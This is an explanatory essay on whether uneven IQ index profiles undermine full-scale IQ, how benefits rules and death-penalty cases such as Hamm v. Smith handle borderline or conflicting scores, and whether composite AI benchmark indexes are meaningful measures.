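Full-scale IQ explained the same share of the variance in reading scores in both groups. In the group with scattered index scores, it explained slightly more of the variance in writing but about 10 percentage points less in fluency and in calculation. Slaughter concludes that there were no significant differences between the groups, but didn't test the interaction between group and full-scale IQ. For fluency, the correlation with full-scale IQ was 0.59 in the scattered group and 0.67 in the other group. If the true correlations were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about 2 in 100 studies. The same is true of the difference for calculation.

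Full-scale IQ explained less of the variation in fluency and calculation in the scattered group mainly because people with uneven profiles were further from the regression line, in both directions. The slopes for those two tests were only slightly lower. The published figures imply that each extra IQ point went with 0.70 more points of fluency in the flat group and 0.66 in the scattered group, a difference well within chance. For calculation, the slopes were 0.79 and 0.73. For reading (0.51 and 0.58) and writing (0.46 and 0.62), each extra IQ point went with slightly more points in the scattered group.

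### Why an index adds almost nothing when it comes last

Slaughter calls each index's separate contribution trivial. In the scattered group, no index added more than 2.4 points to the prediction of any achievement score. For fluency, the four separate contributions totaled only 1.8 points, although the four indexes together added 22.8.

The 21 points are missing because the WAIS-IV total and indexes use the same ten subtests. Anyone who knows the total and three of the indexes can therefore work out the fourth, with small errors from rounding and irregularities in the norm tables. Slaughter measured each index's contribution as if it entered the equation last, after the total and the other three. At that point an index can add almost no new information, however much the ability it measures matters.

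The full-scale score's correlation with achievement can be misleading, because the score can predict a skill that depends on only one of its indexes. Suppose verbal comprehension and processing speed correlate at 0.5, and reading fluency depends on speed alone, with a correlation of 0.6. Fluency will also correlate with verbal comprehension at 0.3, but only because faster people tend to have higher verbal scores. The total of the two indexes then correlates with fluency at (0.6 + 0.3) / √3, or 0.52, and explains 27% of the variance.

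| Order of entry | First score explains | Second score adds | Third score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, verbal, speed | 27% | 9 | 0 |
| Total, speed, verbal | 27% | 9 | 0 |
| Verbal, speed, total | 9% | 27 | 0 |
| Speed, verbal, total | 36% | 0 | 0 |

Processing speed is the only ability that affects fluency here, yet it adds nothing when it enters last. Verbal comprehension has no effect of its own, but it adds 9 points when it enters after the total, because combining it with the total shows how much of the total came from speed. The total also adds nothing once both indexes are in the equation, so the full-scale IQ is trivial by the same standard that makes each index trivial.

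The claim that the total is a stronger predictor than the indexes combined also depends on the order of entry. In the scattered group, the total entered first and explained 34.8% of the variance in fluency, and the indexes then added 22.8 points. The 34.8% includes everything the total and the indexes explain in common. If the four indexes had entered first, they would have explained about 58% by themselves, and the total would have added close to nothing.

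A reasonable argument for entering the total first is that one score is simpler than four, so the indexes are needed only if together they improve the prediction. In the scattered group, they did. Slaughter uses a common scale on which 1% of variance is a small effect, 9% a medium one and 25% a large one. On that scale, the indexes had a medium effect on every achievement score, close to large for fluency. With several hundred people in the analysis, four extra predictors would raise the variance explained by only about one percentage point through chance. "Trivial" accurately describes what one index adds after all the others, but a clinician who reads a profile uses the indexes together.

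Some researchers avoid the overlap by splitting each subtest score into a general part and a specific part that don't correlate. *Structure of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Gomez, Vance and Watson, 2016) reports this analysis for 812 children with ADHD. Only the general factor was strong enough to interpret, and it predicted reading and arithmetic, so the researchers favor the full-scale IQ over the index scores. But their method assigns what all the subtests share to the general factor, which is much the same choice as entering the total first in a regression.

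### One equation can fit both groups

The same two-index example explains most of the pattern in Slaughter's table. Suppose fluency depends on processing speed in the same way for everyone, and we sort people by the gap between their two scores, using the cutoffs from the previous section.

| Group | Explained by total | Added by indexes | Typical error, total alone | Typical error with indexes |
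|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27% | 9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Gap of less than 7.5 points | 29% | 1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Gap of more than 15 points | 24% | 20 | 14.0 | 12.0 |

In all three groups, each extra point on the total goes with 0.52 extra points of fluency. The total explains less of the variation in fluency in the uneven group because people there with the same total can differ widely in speed, and therefore in fluency. In the flat group, people with the same total have similar speeds, so the index scores add little to the prediction.

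Slaughter's fluency results show the same pattern. The slopes were similar, and the total had a larger error in the scattered group, but with the indexes in the equation the error was about 9 points in both groups. So people with uneven profiles were not much harder to predict than anyone else, except when the total was the only predictor.

The example also changes how to read the matched studies. Watkins and colleagues found no interaction, as expected if one equation holds for everybody. But the total could still miss a lot about people with large gaps. The interaction test detects whether an IQ point predicts a different amount of achievement for them, whereas clinicians who withhold the total usually worry that it hides a difference between two people with the same IQ.

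### Two studies in which the prediction weakened

Some researchers have found a change in the slope itself, which sorting alone can't produce. Kim, Levine and colleagues (2025), from a children's hospital in Ohio, presented *Elevated Scatter in WISC-V IQ Profiles Weakens the Validity of FSIQ* at the Gatlinburg Conference on developmental disabilities research. They studied 76 patients aged 6 to 16 who had taken the WISC-V and the Woodcock-Johnson achievement tests. About half were autistic and 59% had ADHD. For four of six achievement scores, they found a significant negative interaction between IQ and scatter, meaning that a given difference in IQ predicted a smaller difference in achievement when scatter was higher.

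Each additional IQ point predicted 0.92 more points of overall achievement when the gap between index scores was 15 points, 0.71 when it was 30 and 0.51 when it was 45. The decline was steepest for academic skills, from 1.13 with no gap to 0.18 with a gap of 45. If these figures are right, the full-scale score is nearly useless for predicting the academic skills of a child whose index scores are as uneven as person B's.

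The estimates are less reliable at the extremes. Nobody in the sample had a gap below 11, so the slope for a flat profile is an extrapolation. Gaps went up to 69 points, but the equation for academic skills gives a slope of zero at a gap of about 54 and a negative slope beyond that. This would mean that among children with very uneven profiles, those with higher IQs have worse academic skills, which is hard to believe. More likely, a few unusual patients skewed the slope, or the true relationship isn't linear. A standard correction for testing six outcomes would also leave only two of the four interactions significant, those for academic skills and academic fluency.

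Slaughter's much larger sample doesn't show the same effect. If the average gaps in the flat and scattered groups differed by about 15 points, the Ohio fluency result would imply a slope about 0.29 lower in the scattered group. The actual difference in Slaughter's sample was 0.03. The Ohio patients were children with more severe difficulties, so both results could be correct for their own populations. Establishing that would take a larger study of such children, and until then the matched studies deserve more weight.

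Some subtests may work differently for autistic children. *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children with neurodevelopmental* (2025) describes research in which autistic children's Coding and Digit Span scores differed systematically from those of other children with the same general ability. The GAI, which leaves out both subtests, did not have this problem. Such a problem would be a good reason to treat an autistic child's full-scale IQ with caution, but it doesn't easily explain the weaker slope, because Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of scatter between patients with and without autism.

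Lenhard and Daseking used the IQ scores of 2,570 children from the German norm samples of the WISC-IV and WISC-V to predict school grades in mathematics and German. They measured the gap between the GAI, which covers reasoning, and the CPI, which covers memory and speed, rather than the gap between the highest and lowest index. They chose among predictors with lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero.

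For most children, adding the GAI or CPI to the full-scale IQ improved the prediction of achievement very little. But among elementary school children with an unusually large gap between the GAI and CPI, the full-scale IQ lost its predictive value. For these children, the CPI best predicted reading and writing, while mathematics grades followed the lower of the two scores.

This effect is larger than sorting alone would produce, since in the two-index example the total still explains about 21% of the variance among the 10% of people with the largest gaps. But the group was small. Only 686 of the children were in elementary school, and about 34 to 69 of them had an unusual gap, if that means the top 5% to 10%. Lenhard and Daseking believed that nobody had directly tested whether uneven abilities make the total a weaker predictor, although the matched American studies were then more than a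 decade old. Those studies used achievement tests rather than grades, and a teacher's grade may depend more on finishing work on time and paying attention, which the CPI partly measures.

### Does the weakest ability set the limit?

The result for mathematics suggests a noncompensatory rule, in which a child's lowest ability caps performance. Lenhard and Daseking call this a deficit model and contrast it with the compensation model that a total assumes. The two models make different predictions about matched groups. For any two scores:

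lowest score = average of the two − half the gap

If achievement followed the lowest score, children with a gap of 20 points would perform as if their average were 10 points lower. The slope for IQ could stay the same, but children with uneven profiles would achieve less than children with even profiles and the same full-scale IQ, so *c* in the equation for scatter would be negative. Watkins and colleagues matched children on IQ and found no significant effect of this kind in any of their three samples, so the weakest ability doesn't seem to limit performance on reading and mathematics tests in general.

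Slaughter's figures support the same conclusion, with one qualification. At a full-scale IQ of 100, they imply an average reading score of about 95 in the scattered group and 94 in the flat group. The averages are 93 and 96 for fluency, and 93 and 97 for calculation. The scattered group fell short only in fluency and calculation, which both include timed arithmetic. Its weakest ability was processing speed, with an average of 91, and its strongest was verbal comprehension, with an average of 112. If the lowest ability capped achievement in general, the group's reading should have suffered too. A simpler explanation is that speed matters more for timed work than its share of the full-scale score suggests.

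Uneven abilities may matter more for young children. A child who still has to sound out every word uses much of their working memory to read a sentence, and a good vocabulary can't fully make up for that. By secondary school, most pupils read automatically, and schoolwork depends more on understanding. Partly for this reason, Lenhard and Daseking expected uneven abilities to have stronger effects in elementary school, and that is where they found them.

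### Predicting a group and describing one person

A prediction that is accurate on average can be far off for an individual, even one with a flat profile. In Slaughter's scattered group, a person with an IQ of 106 has a predicted fluency score of about 97. With a typical error of 11 points, the 95% range runs from about 75 to 119. In the flat group, the range would be about 19 points either side of the prediction instead of 22. A clinician who withholds the full-scale score in uneven profiles because of its wide error should be nearly as cautious about it in even ones.

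For person B, using the index scores would change the prediction as well as narrow it. In the two-index example, B has a verbal score of 130 and a speed score of 83. The total predicts a fluency score of 104, while the speed score alone predicts 90. Each prediction is correct on average for people with the score it is based on, but the second uses the information that matters for B. The 14-point difference could determine whether a college offers B extra time in exams.

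But clinicians usually don't know which equation applies. Slaughter's gains come from statistical weights fitted to several hundred people from one clinic. A clinician reading a single profile has to choose the weights by judgment, and may give a low score more importance than the evidence supports. The gains in the table are therefore an upper limit on what an informal reading of the indexes can achieve. A published equation for each achievement score, tested on new people, would bring clinical practice closer to that limit.

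The evidence for using cognitive scores to choose a treatment is weaker. Slaughter cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Burns and colleagues of studies that based teaching plans on these scores. The effects were mostly small, and the researchers concluded that cognitive tests have little or no use in planning help with reading and mathematics. Studies of methods that diagnose learning disabilities from a pattern of strengths and weaknesses have also found that these methods miss many cases and often flag children who don't have a learning disability. Knowing that B is slow may improve a forecast of B's timed work without helping a teacher decide what to do about it.

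Defenders of the full-scale IQ have good evidence that it still predicts achievement when index scores differ by 23 points, so a clinician who drops it because of such a gap loses useful information. They also claim that scatter among the index scores doesn't matter, which is wrong for timed schoolwork and doubtful for young children whose reasoning scores are very far from their memory or speed scores. Clinicians who emphasize profiles are right that the index scores together give more information about an uneven person than the total does, but this is a reason for adding the indexes to the report, not for removing the total. Neither side has yet shown how large a gap, if any, makes a child's total not worth reporting.

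## How diagnosis, benefits and the courts handle uneven or conflicting scores

A clinician who doubts a full-scale IQ can say so and describe the separate abilities instead, but a benefits office or a court has to answer yes or no, often with a cutoff at an IQ of 70. About 2% of people score that low. How officials treat an uneven profile or several conflicting tests can decide whether someone just above the cutoff gets a disability payment or, in some American states, can be executed.

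### The three-part definition of intellectual disability

Intellectual disability, called mental retardation in older documents, has three elements: low general intellectual functioning; poor adaptive functioning, meaning serious difficulty with everyday demands such as communicating, handling money and looking after oneself; and onset during childhood or adolescence. "Low" usually means about two standard deviations below average, an IQ of about 70.

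The definition is noncompensatory because a person must meet all three elements. Someone with an IQ of 65 who lives and works independently doesn't qualify. But the IQ score used for the first element is compensatory, so a strength in one ability can raise it above 70 despite a severe weakness in another.

The two main American manuals for diagnosing intellectual disability, both quoted in the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), treat the IQ cutoff as flexible. DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, says that IQ scores alone are not enough for a diagnosis. The 2013 edition, DSM-5, says that someone with an IQ above 70 may have adaptive problems so severe that they function like someone with a lower score. It also warns that very discrepant subtest scores may make an overall IQ invalid, but doesn't specify how large the discrepancy must be. The manual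 of the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) sets the IQ criterion at two standard deviations below the mean. In its brief to the Court, the AAIDD said that no single method is mandatory when a person has several scores, and that clinicians must judge how valid each one is.

### Social Security's listing 12.05

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working, and it needs a rule that thousands of officials can apply in the same way. Its current rule for intellectual disability is Social Security Administration listing 12.05. For people who can take an IQ test, the listing has three requirements:

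1. A full-scale IQ of 70 or below, or a full-scale IQ of 71 to 75 with a verbal or performance (nonverbal) score of 70 or below.
2. An extreme limitation in one of four areas, or a marked limitation in two: understanding, remembering or applying information; interacting with others; concentrating and keeping up a pace; and adapting or managing oneself.
3. Evidence that the disorder began before age 22.

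People who can't take a test because of their disability can qualify under a separate paragraph if they depend on others for needs such as eating and bathing.

Under the IQ criterion, only the total score counts unless it is between 71 and 75. In that range, one low part score can decide the outcome, even if the other part scores are high. The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Using Intelligence Tests to Evaluate Cognitive Disorders, Including Intellectual Disorder* (2023), let officials use part scores for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, but not for working memory or processing speed. The part score must also come from the same test on the same day as the total. For example, officials may not combine a total of 72 from 2018 with a verbal score of 68 from 2013.

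The table applies the rule to three invented people, using the same simplified model as before. All three have a full-scale IQ of 73.

| | Person C | Person D | Person E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 66 | 79 | 81 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 90 | 79 | 90 |
| Working memory | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Processing speed | 78 | 78 | 66 |
| Total-only rule, cutoff 70 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
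| Listing 12.05, IQ criterion | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 23-point rule | No global score | Report 73 | Report a GAI of 83 |

Only person C meets the listing's IQ criterion. D's scores are all equally low, but none is 70 or below, and E's low score is in an ability the listing doesn't count. A clinician who followed the 23-point rule would give officials no overall score for C and a score for E that is ten points higher than E's full-scale IQ. D and E could still apply under the agency's listings for other mental disorders.

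### Where the 71-to-75 band came from

The band comes from a report that the agency commissioned, the National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002). At the time, the agency accepted a verbal, performance or full-scale IQ of 70 or below, and a low verbal or performance score qualified however high the full-scale score was. The report's committee considered keeping that practice or accepting only full-scale scores, as the professional associations did. It rejected a full-scale-only rule partly because the change would disrupt the agency and the people already receiving benefits. It also thought that in some cases the full-scale score was a "meaningless artifact."

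The committee compromised by letting a part score decide only if the total was between 71 and 75 and there was reason to think the total invalid. The part score had to come from a scale closely related to the general factor, which favored verbal and reasoning scores over short-term memory. The committee set the limit at 75 because someone with a verbal score near 70 and average nonverbal ability would have a total in the low average range and probably wouldn't be intellectually disabled. One member, Keith Widaman, disagreed and considered verbal and fluid ability broad enough that a reliable score of 70 or below on either should be sufficient, whatever the total.

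The agency adopted the band but left out the condition that the total must be suspect. The committee's example of a suspect total was that of a person with a speech disorder and a low verbal score. If person C had a speech disorder, the verbal score of 66 and the total of 73 would both be misleadingly low. The perceptual score of 90 would be the better estimate, so C would not qualify under the committee's version. Under the listing as written, the 66 meets the IQ criterion unless a qualified specialist concludes that the scores are inaccurate.

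In the four-index model with correlations of 0.5, about 2.5% of people have a total of 70 or below after rounding. About 3.4% meet the listing's IQ criterion, and about 5% would have met the IQ requirement under the agency's older practice. The actual differences are probably smaller, because verbal and nonverbal subtests make up more of a real total than of the model's. Far fewer people would receive benefits under any of these rules, because not everyone with a qualifying score has the serious adaptive problems that are also required.

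### Atkins, Hall and the margin of error

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is unconstitutional, reasoning that they are less culpable and less able to control their behavior or weigh its consequences. The Court let states define intellectual disability, and several adopted an IQ cutoff of 70. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) describes how later rulings limited states' use of such cutoffs.

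The most important of these cases was *Hall v. Florida* (2014). Florida courts refused to hear other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had a score of 70 or below, and Hall's seven admissible scores ran from 71 to 80. The Supreme Court held that states must treat a score as a range that allows for measurement error. If the range reaches 70, the prisoner can present evidence of poor adaptive functioning. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied this rule to a score of 74, which had a range of 69 to 79.

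Social Security officials may not make this adjustment. The agency tells them to use the score as obtained, because the 71-to-75 band already allows for totals slightly above 70. Someone with a total of 74 and every part score above 70 does not meet the agency's IQ criterion, but a court deciding whether the state may execute that person would have to consider other evidence. The stricter benefits rule is easier to defend because someone wrongly denied benefits can apply again.

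### Hamm v. Smith

Neither *Hall* nor *Moore* settled how courts should treat several IQ scores from one person. Joseph Clifton Smith, convicted of a 1997 murder in Alabama, had taken five IQ tests over about 35 years and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove that he probably has an IQ of 70 or below. A federal district court called the case close, considered evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed.

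The state's expert, who had given the test on which Smith scored 74, testified that the scatter among the subtests pointed to a learning disability and that Smith's true ability was in the low average range. This testimony used the variability hypothesis against Smith. Research on scatter gives that hypothesis little support and doesn't suggest that totals in uneven profiles are too low, so the expert would have needed some other reason to think that Smith's weaker subtests misrepresented his ability.

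The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. On May 21, 2026, it voted 5 to 4 to dismiss the case, saying in a single sentence that it should not have taken the case. The ruling in Smith's favor stands, and the question stays with the states, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability Geography and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes.

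Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the case gave the Court no basis for choosing a method. The parties agreed that the Constitution doesn't require any particular formula, and none of the three experts had used one. Each had considered the scores together with other evidence.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that without clear rules, these cases become contests between experts. He would let courts use any sound statistical method and reject a claim on IQ alone if that method puts the prisoner's IQ above 70. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined that part of the dissent. Thomas wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

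The justices disagreed about whether evidence from daily life can offset an IQ slightly above 70. Alito treated IQ as a separate requirement that a prisoner must meet first, based only on scores and statistics. Sotomayor thought that when scores are close to the cutoff, a court should consider how the person functions before deciding. Her approach is closer to clinical practice, but it makes outcomes harder to predict. The lower courts acknowledged that the outcome of Smith's case depended largely on which expert the judge believed.

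### Six ways to combine five scores

Alabama suggested several acceptable methods, and Alito endorsed two of them, the composite and the median. The table shows the result each would give for Smith. It also shows the result of using the lowest score, a method Alito attributed to the Eleventh Circuit's first decision in 2023. That court later said it had considered all the evidence together.

| Method | Result for Smith |
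|---|---|
| Low end of the lowest score's error range | 69 |
| Composite of all five | 73.5 to 74.3 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the 95% ranges of the three latest tests | 72 to 78 |
| Highest score | 78 |

The composite here treats the five tests as equally good measures of the same thing, with a correlation of *r* between every pair. The scores add up to 373, and the formula from the worked example becomes:

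composite = 100 + (373 − 500) / √(5 + 20*r*)

If *r* is 0.97, the reliability of the current adult test within one sitting, the composite is 74.3, with a 95% range of about 72 to 77. If *r* is 0.90, close to the correlation between children's full-scale IQs about three years apart, the composite is 73.5, with a range of about 69 to 78. Alito would let a court reject a claim if the composite's range stays above 70. Smith would therefore lose if *r* is 0.97 but could continue if it is 0.90, so even the most mathematical method depends on an expert's judgment about which kinds of error to count.

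Smith's five scores support the higher value of *r* because they differ by only 6 points, from 72 to 78. If a person's ability never changed and each test had a typical error of 2.6 points, five scores would span about 6 points. The highest would be about 3 points too high on average and the lowest about 3 points too low, so correcting Smith's 78 and 72 gives 75 for both.

Relying on the lowest or highest score also makes the result depend on how many tests a person has taken. Suppose someone's true IQ is 78, each test has a typical error of 3 points, and a court must look further if any score is 73 or below. The chance that the court must look further is about 7% with one test, 29% with five and 50% with ten. Under a rule that uses the highest score, taking more tests makes a claim more likely to fail. If a person's true IQ is 68 and any score of 74 or more defeats the claim, the chance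 of losing rises from about 3% with one test to 16% with five.

Both sides in *Hamm* also relied on doubtful claims about the direction of error. Alito cited researchers who trust higher scores more, on the grounds that anxiety, tiredness or lack of effort can lower a score but nothing can raise it, though practice and outdated norms can both do so. The AAIDD argued that because of regression toward the mean, the true score of someone with several scores far below 100 is likely to be even lower, but regression implies the reverse. It puts the best estimate of Smith's long-run average at about 75, slightly above the average of his five scores. The composite is slightly below that average only because composites lie further from 100 than the average of their parts, as in the worked example.

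### Repeated tests and different abilities

Smith's five totals measured nearly the same thing, so combining them makes sense. If each total is typically off by 2.6 points and the errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 1.2.

Averaging scores reduces error only if the errors are independent, though. The Trump administration, which supported Alabama, compared several IQ tests to several election polls, as Howe reports in *Court to consider the role of IQ tests*, but polls can all be wrong in the same direction. Likewise, if the norms for all five IQ tests were ten years old, the Flynn effect could make every score about 3 points too high, and averaging would not remove this error. In *Hall*, the Court similarly warned that a flawed test, or one given badly each time, can produce consistent but wrong scores.

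Person C's four index scores measure different abilities. Their average of about 79 is more precise than any one of them, but it isn't a better estimate of C's verbal comprehension, because the 24-point gap is mostly real rather than error. Averaging each index separately over five sittings of the whole battery would reduce the typical error of the verbal score from 4.7 points to about 2.1. C's verbal and perceptual abilities would still be far apart, and the agency would still have to decide whether one severe weakness is enough.

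How much weight a low score should get depends on the purpose of the decision. Social Security decides whether someone can work, and many jobs require a minimum level of several abilities at once. A worker who can't follow instructions may be unemployable even with good visual skills, so it is reasonable to give extra weight to a severe weakness. The reasoning in *Atkins* concerns a person's overall ability to understand, plan and control their actions. A low score for copying symbols quickly is weak evidence about that ability on its own, so a broad total, together with evidence of how the person functions, is more relevant.

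Withholding the total can hurt the claimant in either setting, because the claimant has to prove the claim. Suppose a claimant has a full-scale IQ of 69, with a verbal score of 72 and a processing speed score of 95. The total meets Social Security's IQ criterion, and the Social Security Administration (2017) generally presumes that it is accurate. But an examiner's statement that a score is inaccurate counts as evidence against it. If the examiner writes that the 23-point gap makes the total invalid, and the agency's specialists agree, the claimant has no other qualifying score.

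## Whether AI test scores meet the conditions that make a composite meaningful

Joseph Smith's IQ scores were supported by norm samples, trained examiners and decades of research on what an IQ predicts. The single scores that testers give AI systems have much less support. They do meet one condition well, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually score high on other tests if they score high on one, and do so more consistently than people. But there is no agreed population to compare a model with, test conditions differ from model to model, and two models with nearly equal totals can perform very differently in real work.

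### Ten cognitive domains in one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the AI score that most resembles an IQ. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains from the CHC hierarchy, the model that recent Wechsler scales also follow, and each domain counts for a tenth of the total. Many of the tasks are adapted from tests for people, and a system that scored 100% would have reached AGI. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, with each domain marked out of 10.

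| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage. In the storage tasks, a system must recall something from an earlier session, such as a person's name, the ending of a draft novel or the items on a grocery list.

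Some of the domain scores also combine uneven results. Both models got 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval, and all 4 points came from fluency, which includes listing ideas or words quickly. Neither earned any of the 4 points available for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A clinician who found such a gap between two subtests would hesitate to interpret the index score that combines them.

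As with person B, the choice of weights matters because the profile is uneven. If we keep only the five domains closest to the abilities in the WAIS-5 and use its weights (two sevenths each for knowledge and reasoning, and one seventh each for visual processing, working memory and speed), GPT-5 scores 61%. If we keep only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, it scores 90%. This second score is a rough counterpart of the General Ability Index, since it leaves out memory and speed, along with sight and hearing.

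The battery also differs from a Wechsler scale in counting reading and mathematics toward the total. Psychologists measure school achievement separately from IQ, so they can test whether IQ predicts it. The AI score would have to be checked against something else, such as performance at work, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they did not design it to predict automation directly.

They scored only these two models, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models have probably closed some of its gaps. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden rule from feedback. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The tests differ, but a zero for adaptation would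 be surprising for Astra.

### How Epoch and Artificial Analysis calculate their indexes

Most single scores for current AI models combine scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. AI testers call the combined score an index. An AI index therefore corresponds to the full-scale IQ, while a benchmark score is closer to a Wechsler subtest or index score.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs every model on the same set of tests with the same software. The company publishes a weighted average next to the separate results. A weighted average is the simplest kind of compensatory rule, and its value depends on the weights and on which tests the company includes.

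The research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model that can place systems on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every system has a single capability number, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the slope is 0.1, a system 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is a convention. The size of a point is also a convention.

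Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, since one system may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. They cite a related analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second component that separated models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest. The analyst nicknamed this component "Claudiness" because many Claude models had this profile.

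Such differences can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 on the software benchmarks, where Fable scored 167. A company choosing a model to write software would do better to use the software score than the total.

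### People or other models as the norm

A gap of 23 IQ points is about one and a half standard deviations of human scores. A gap of 23 percentage points between an AI system's scores on two benchmarks has no such fixed meaning, because one benchmark may be easier or its scores may vary more across test-takers. To say which of the system's abilities is weaker, we need to know how a reference group scores on both benchmarks.

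Suppose adults average 90% on a reading test, with a standard deviation of 5, and 60% on a set of visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 20. An AI system scores 80% on the reading test and 40% on the puzzles. Relative to people, it is worse at reading than at puzzles, even though its raw reading score is much higher. On the IQ scale, its reading score is 70 and its puzzle score is 85.

Human norms would require giving the AI battery to a representative sample of people. AI testers more often use a target, such as the well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*, or a baseline, such as the one for ARC-AGI-3. These can show that a system has passed a certain mark, but not how widely human scores vary around it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what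 access and effort.

The alternative is to compare a model with other models, but the gap between its scores then depends on which models are chosen. Suppose a system scores 80% on coding and 60% on vision. Among all models from the past three years, the averages are 50% and 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 on both. The system is 1.5 standard deviations above average at coding and 1.0 above at vision, a gap of 7.5 points on the IQ scale. Among the current leading models, the averages are 76% and 64%, with a standard deviation of 4 on both. The system is one standard deviation above average at coding and one below at vision, a gap of 30 points. The total would pass the 23-point rule in the first comparison and fail it in the second.

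Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they choose which age group to compare a 70-year-old with, but they can sample each age group properly. A leaderboard includes whatever models companies happen to release and testers choose to run. The July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis that Zhu studied had 548 entries, and the same model could appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the analysis.

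Compared with one another, these models have fairly flat profiles. The average correlation between two of the 12 benchmarks was 0.79. By the earlier formula, the average gap between a model's highest and lowest scores on four benchmarks would be about 14 points on the IQ scale, compared with 22 points for four human index scores that correlate at 0.5. A model would need scores on about 12 benchmarks to show the same average gap as a person does on four indexes.

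So models look jagged mainly when compared with people. If every model scored zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, all of them would count as average at it under norms based on models. Such norms are useful for choosing between models, but they can hide a weakness all the models share. Human norms or a fixed standard for the job would be more useful for deciding whether an AI can replace a person.

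Norms of either kind fail when everyone gets nearly full marks. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models all scored 100% on a 50-question test of learned knowledge. The standard deviation was zero, so nobody can convert those scores to the IQ scale. If one model had missed one question, it would have appeared far below the others. Models soon get nearly full marks on AI tests, and the makers replace the tests within a year or two, while a Wechsler edition lasts a decade or more.

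The replacements also change the totals. On an old version of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, but on the current version both score 53, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). Epoch's scores can also shift. Lee gives 164 for Fable 5.1, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives 166 in October, presumably because Epoch had added results and refitted the scale. A two-point difference between models on Epoch's index therefore deserves little weight.

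### The general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested for Spearman's pattern in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in these scores. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on this factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measure what a model has learned.

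Earlier studies had found more than one dimension. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modeling, a trade-off that a total score could have hidden. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 open models. Their first component was close to an average of all the tests, and smaller ones reflected reasoning and programming. The number of factors depends partly on the researcher's rule for when to stop extracting them, as with the Wechsler scales.

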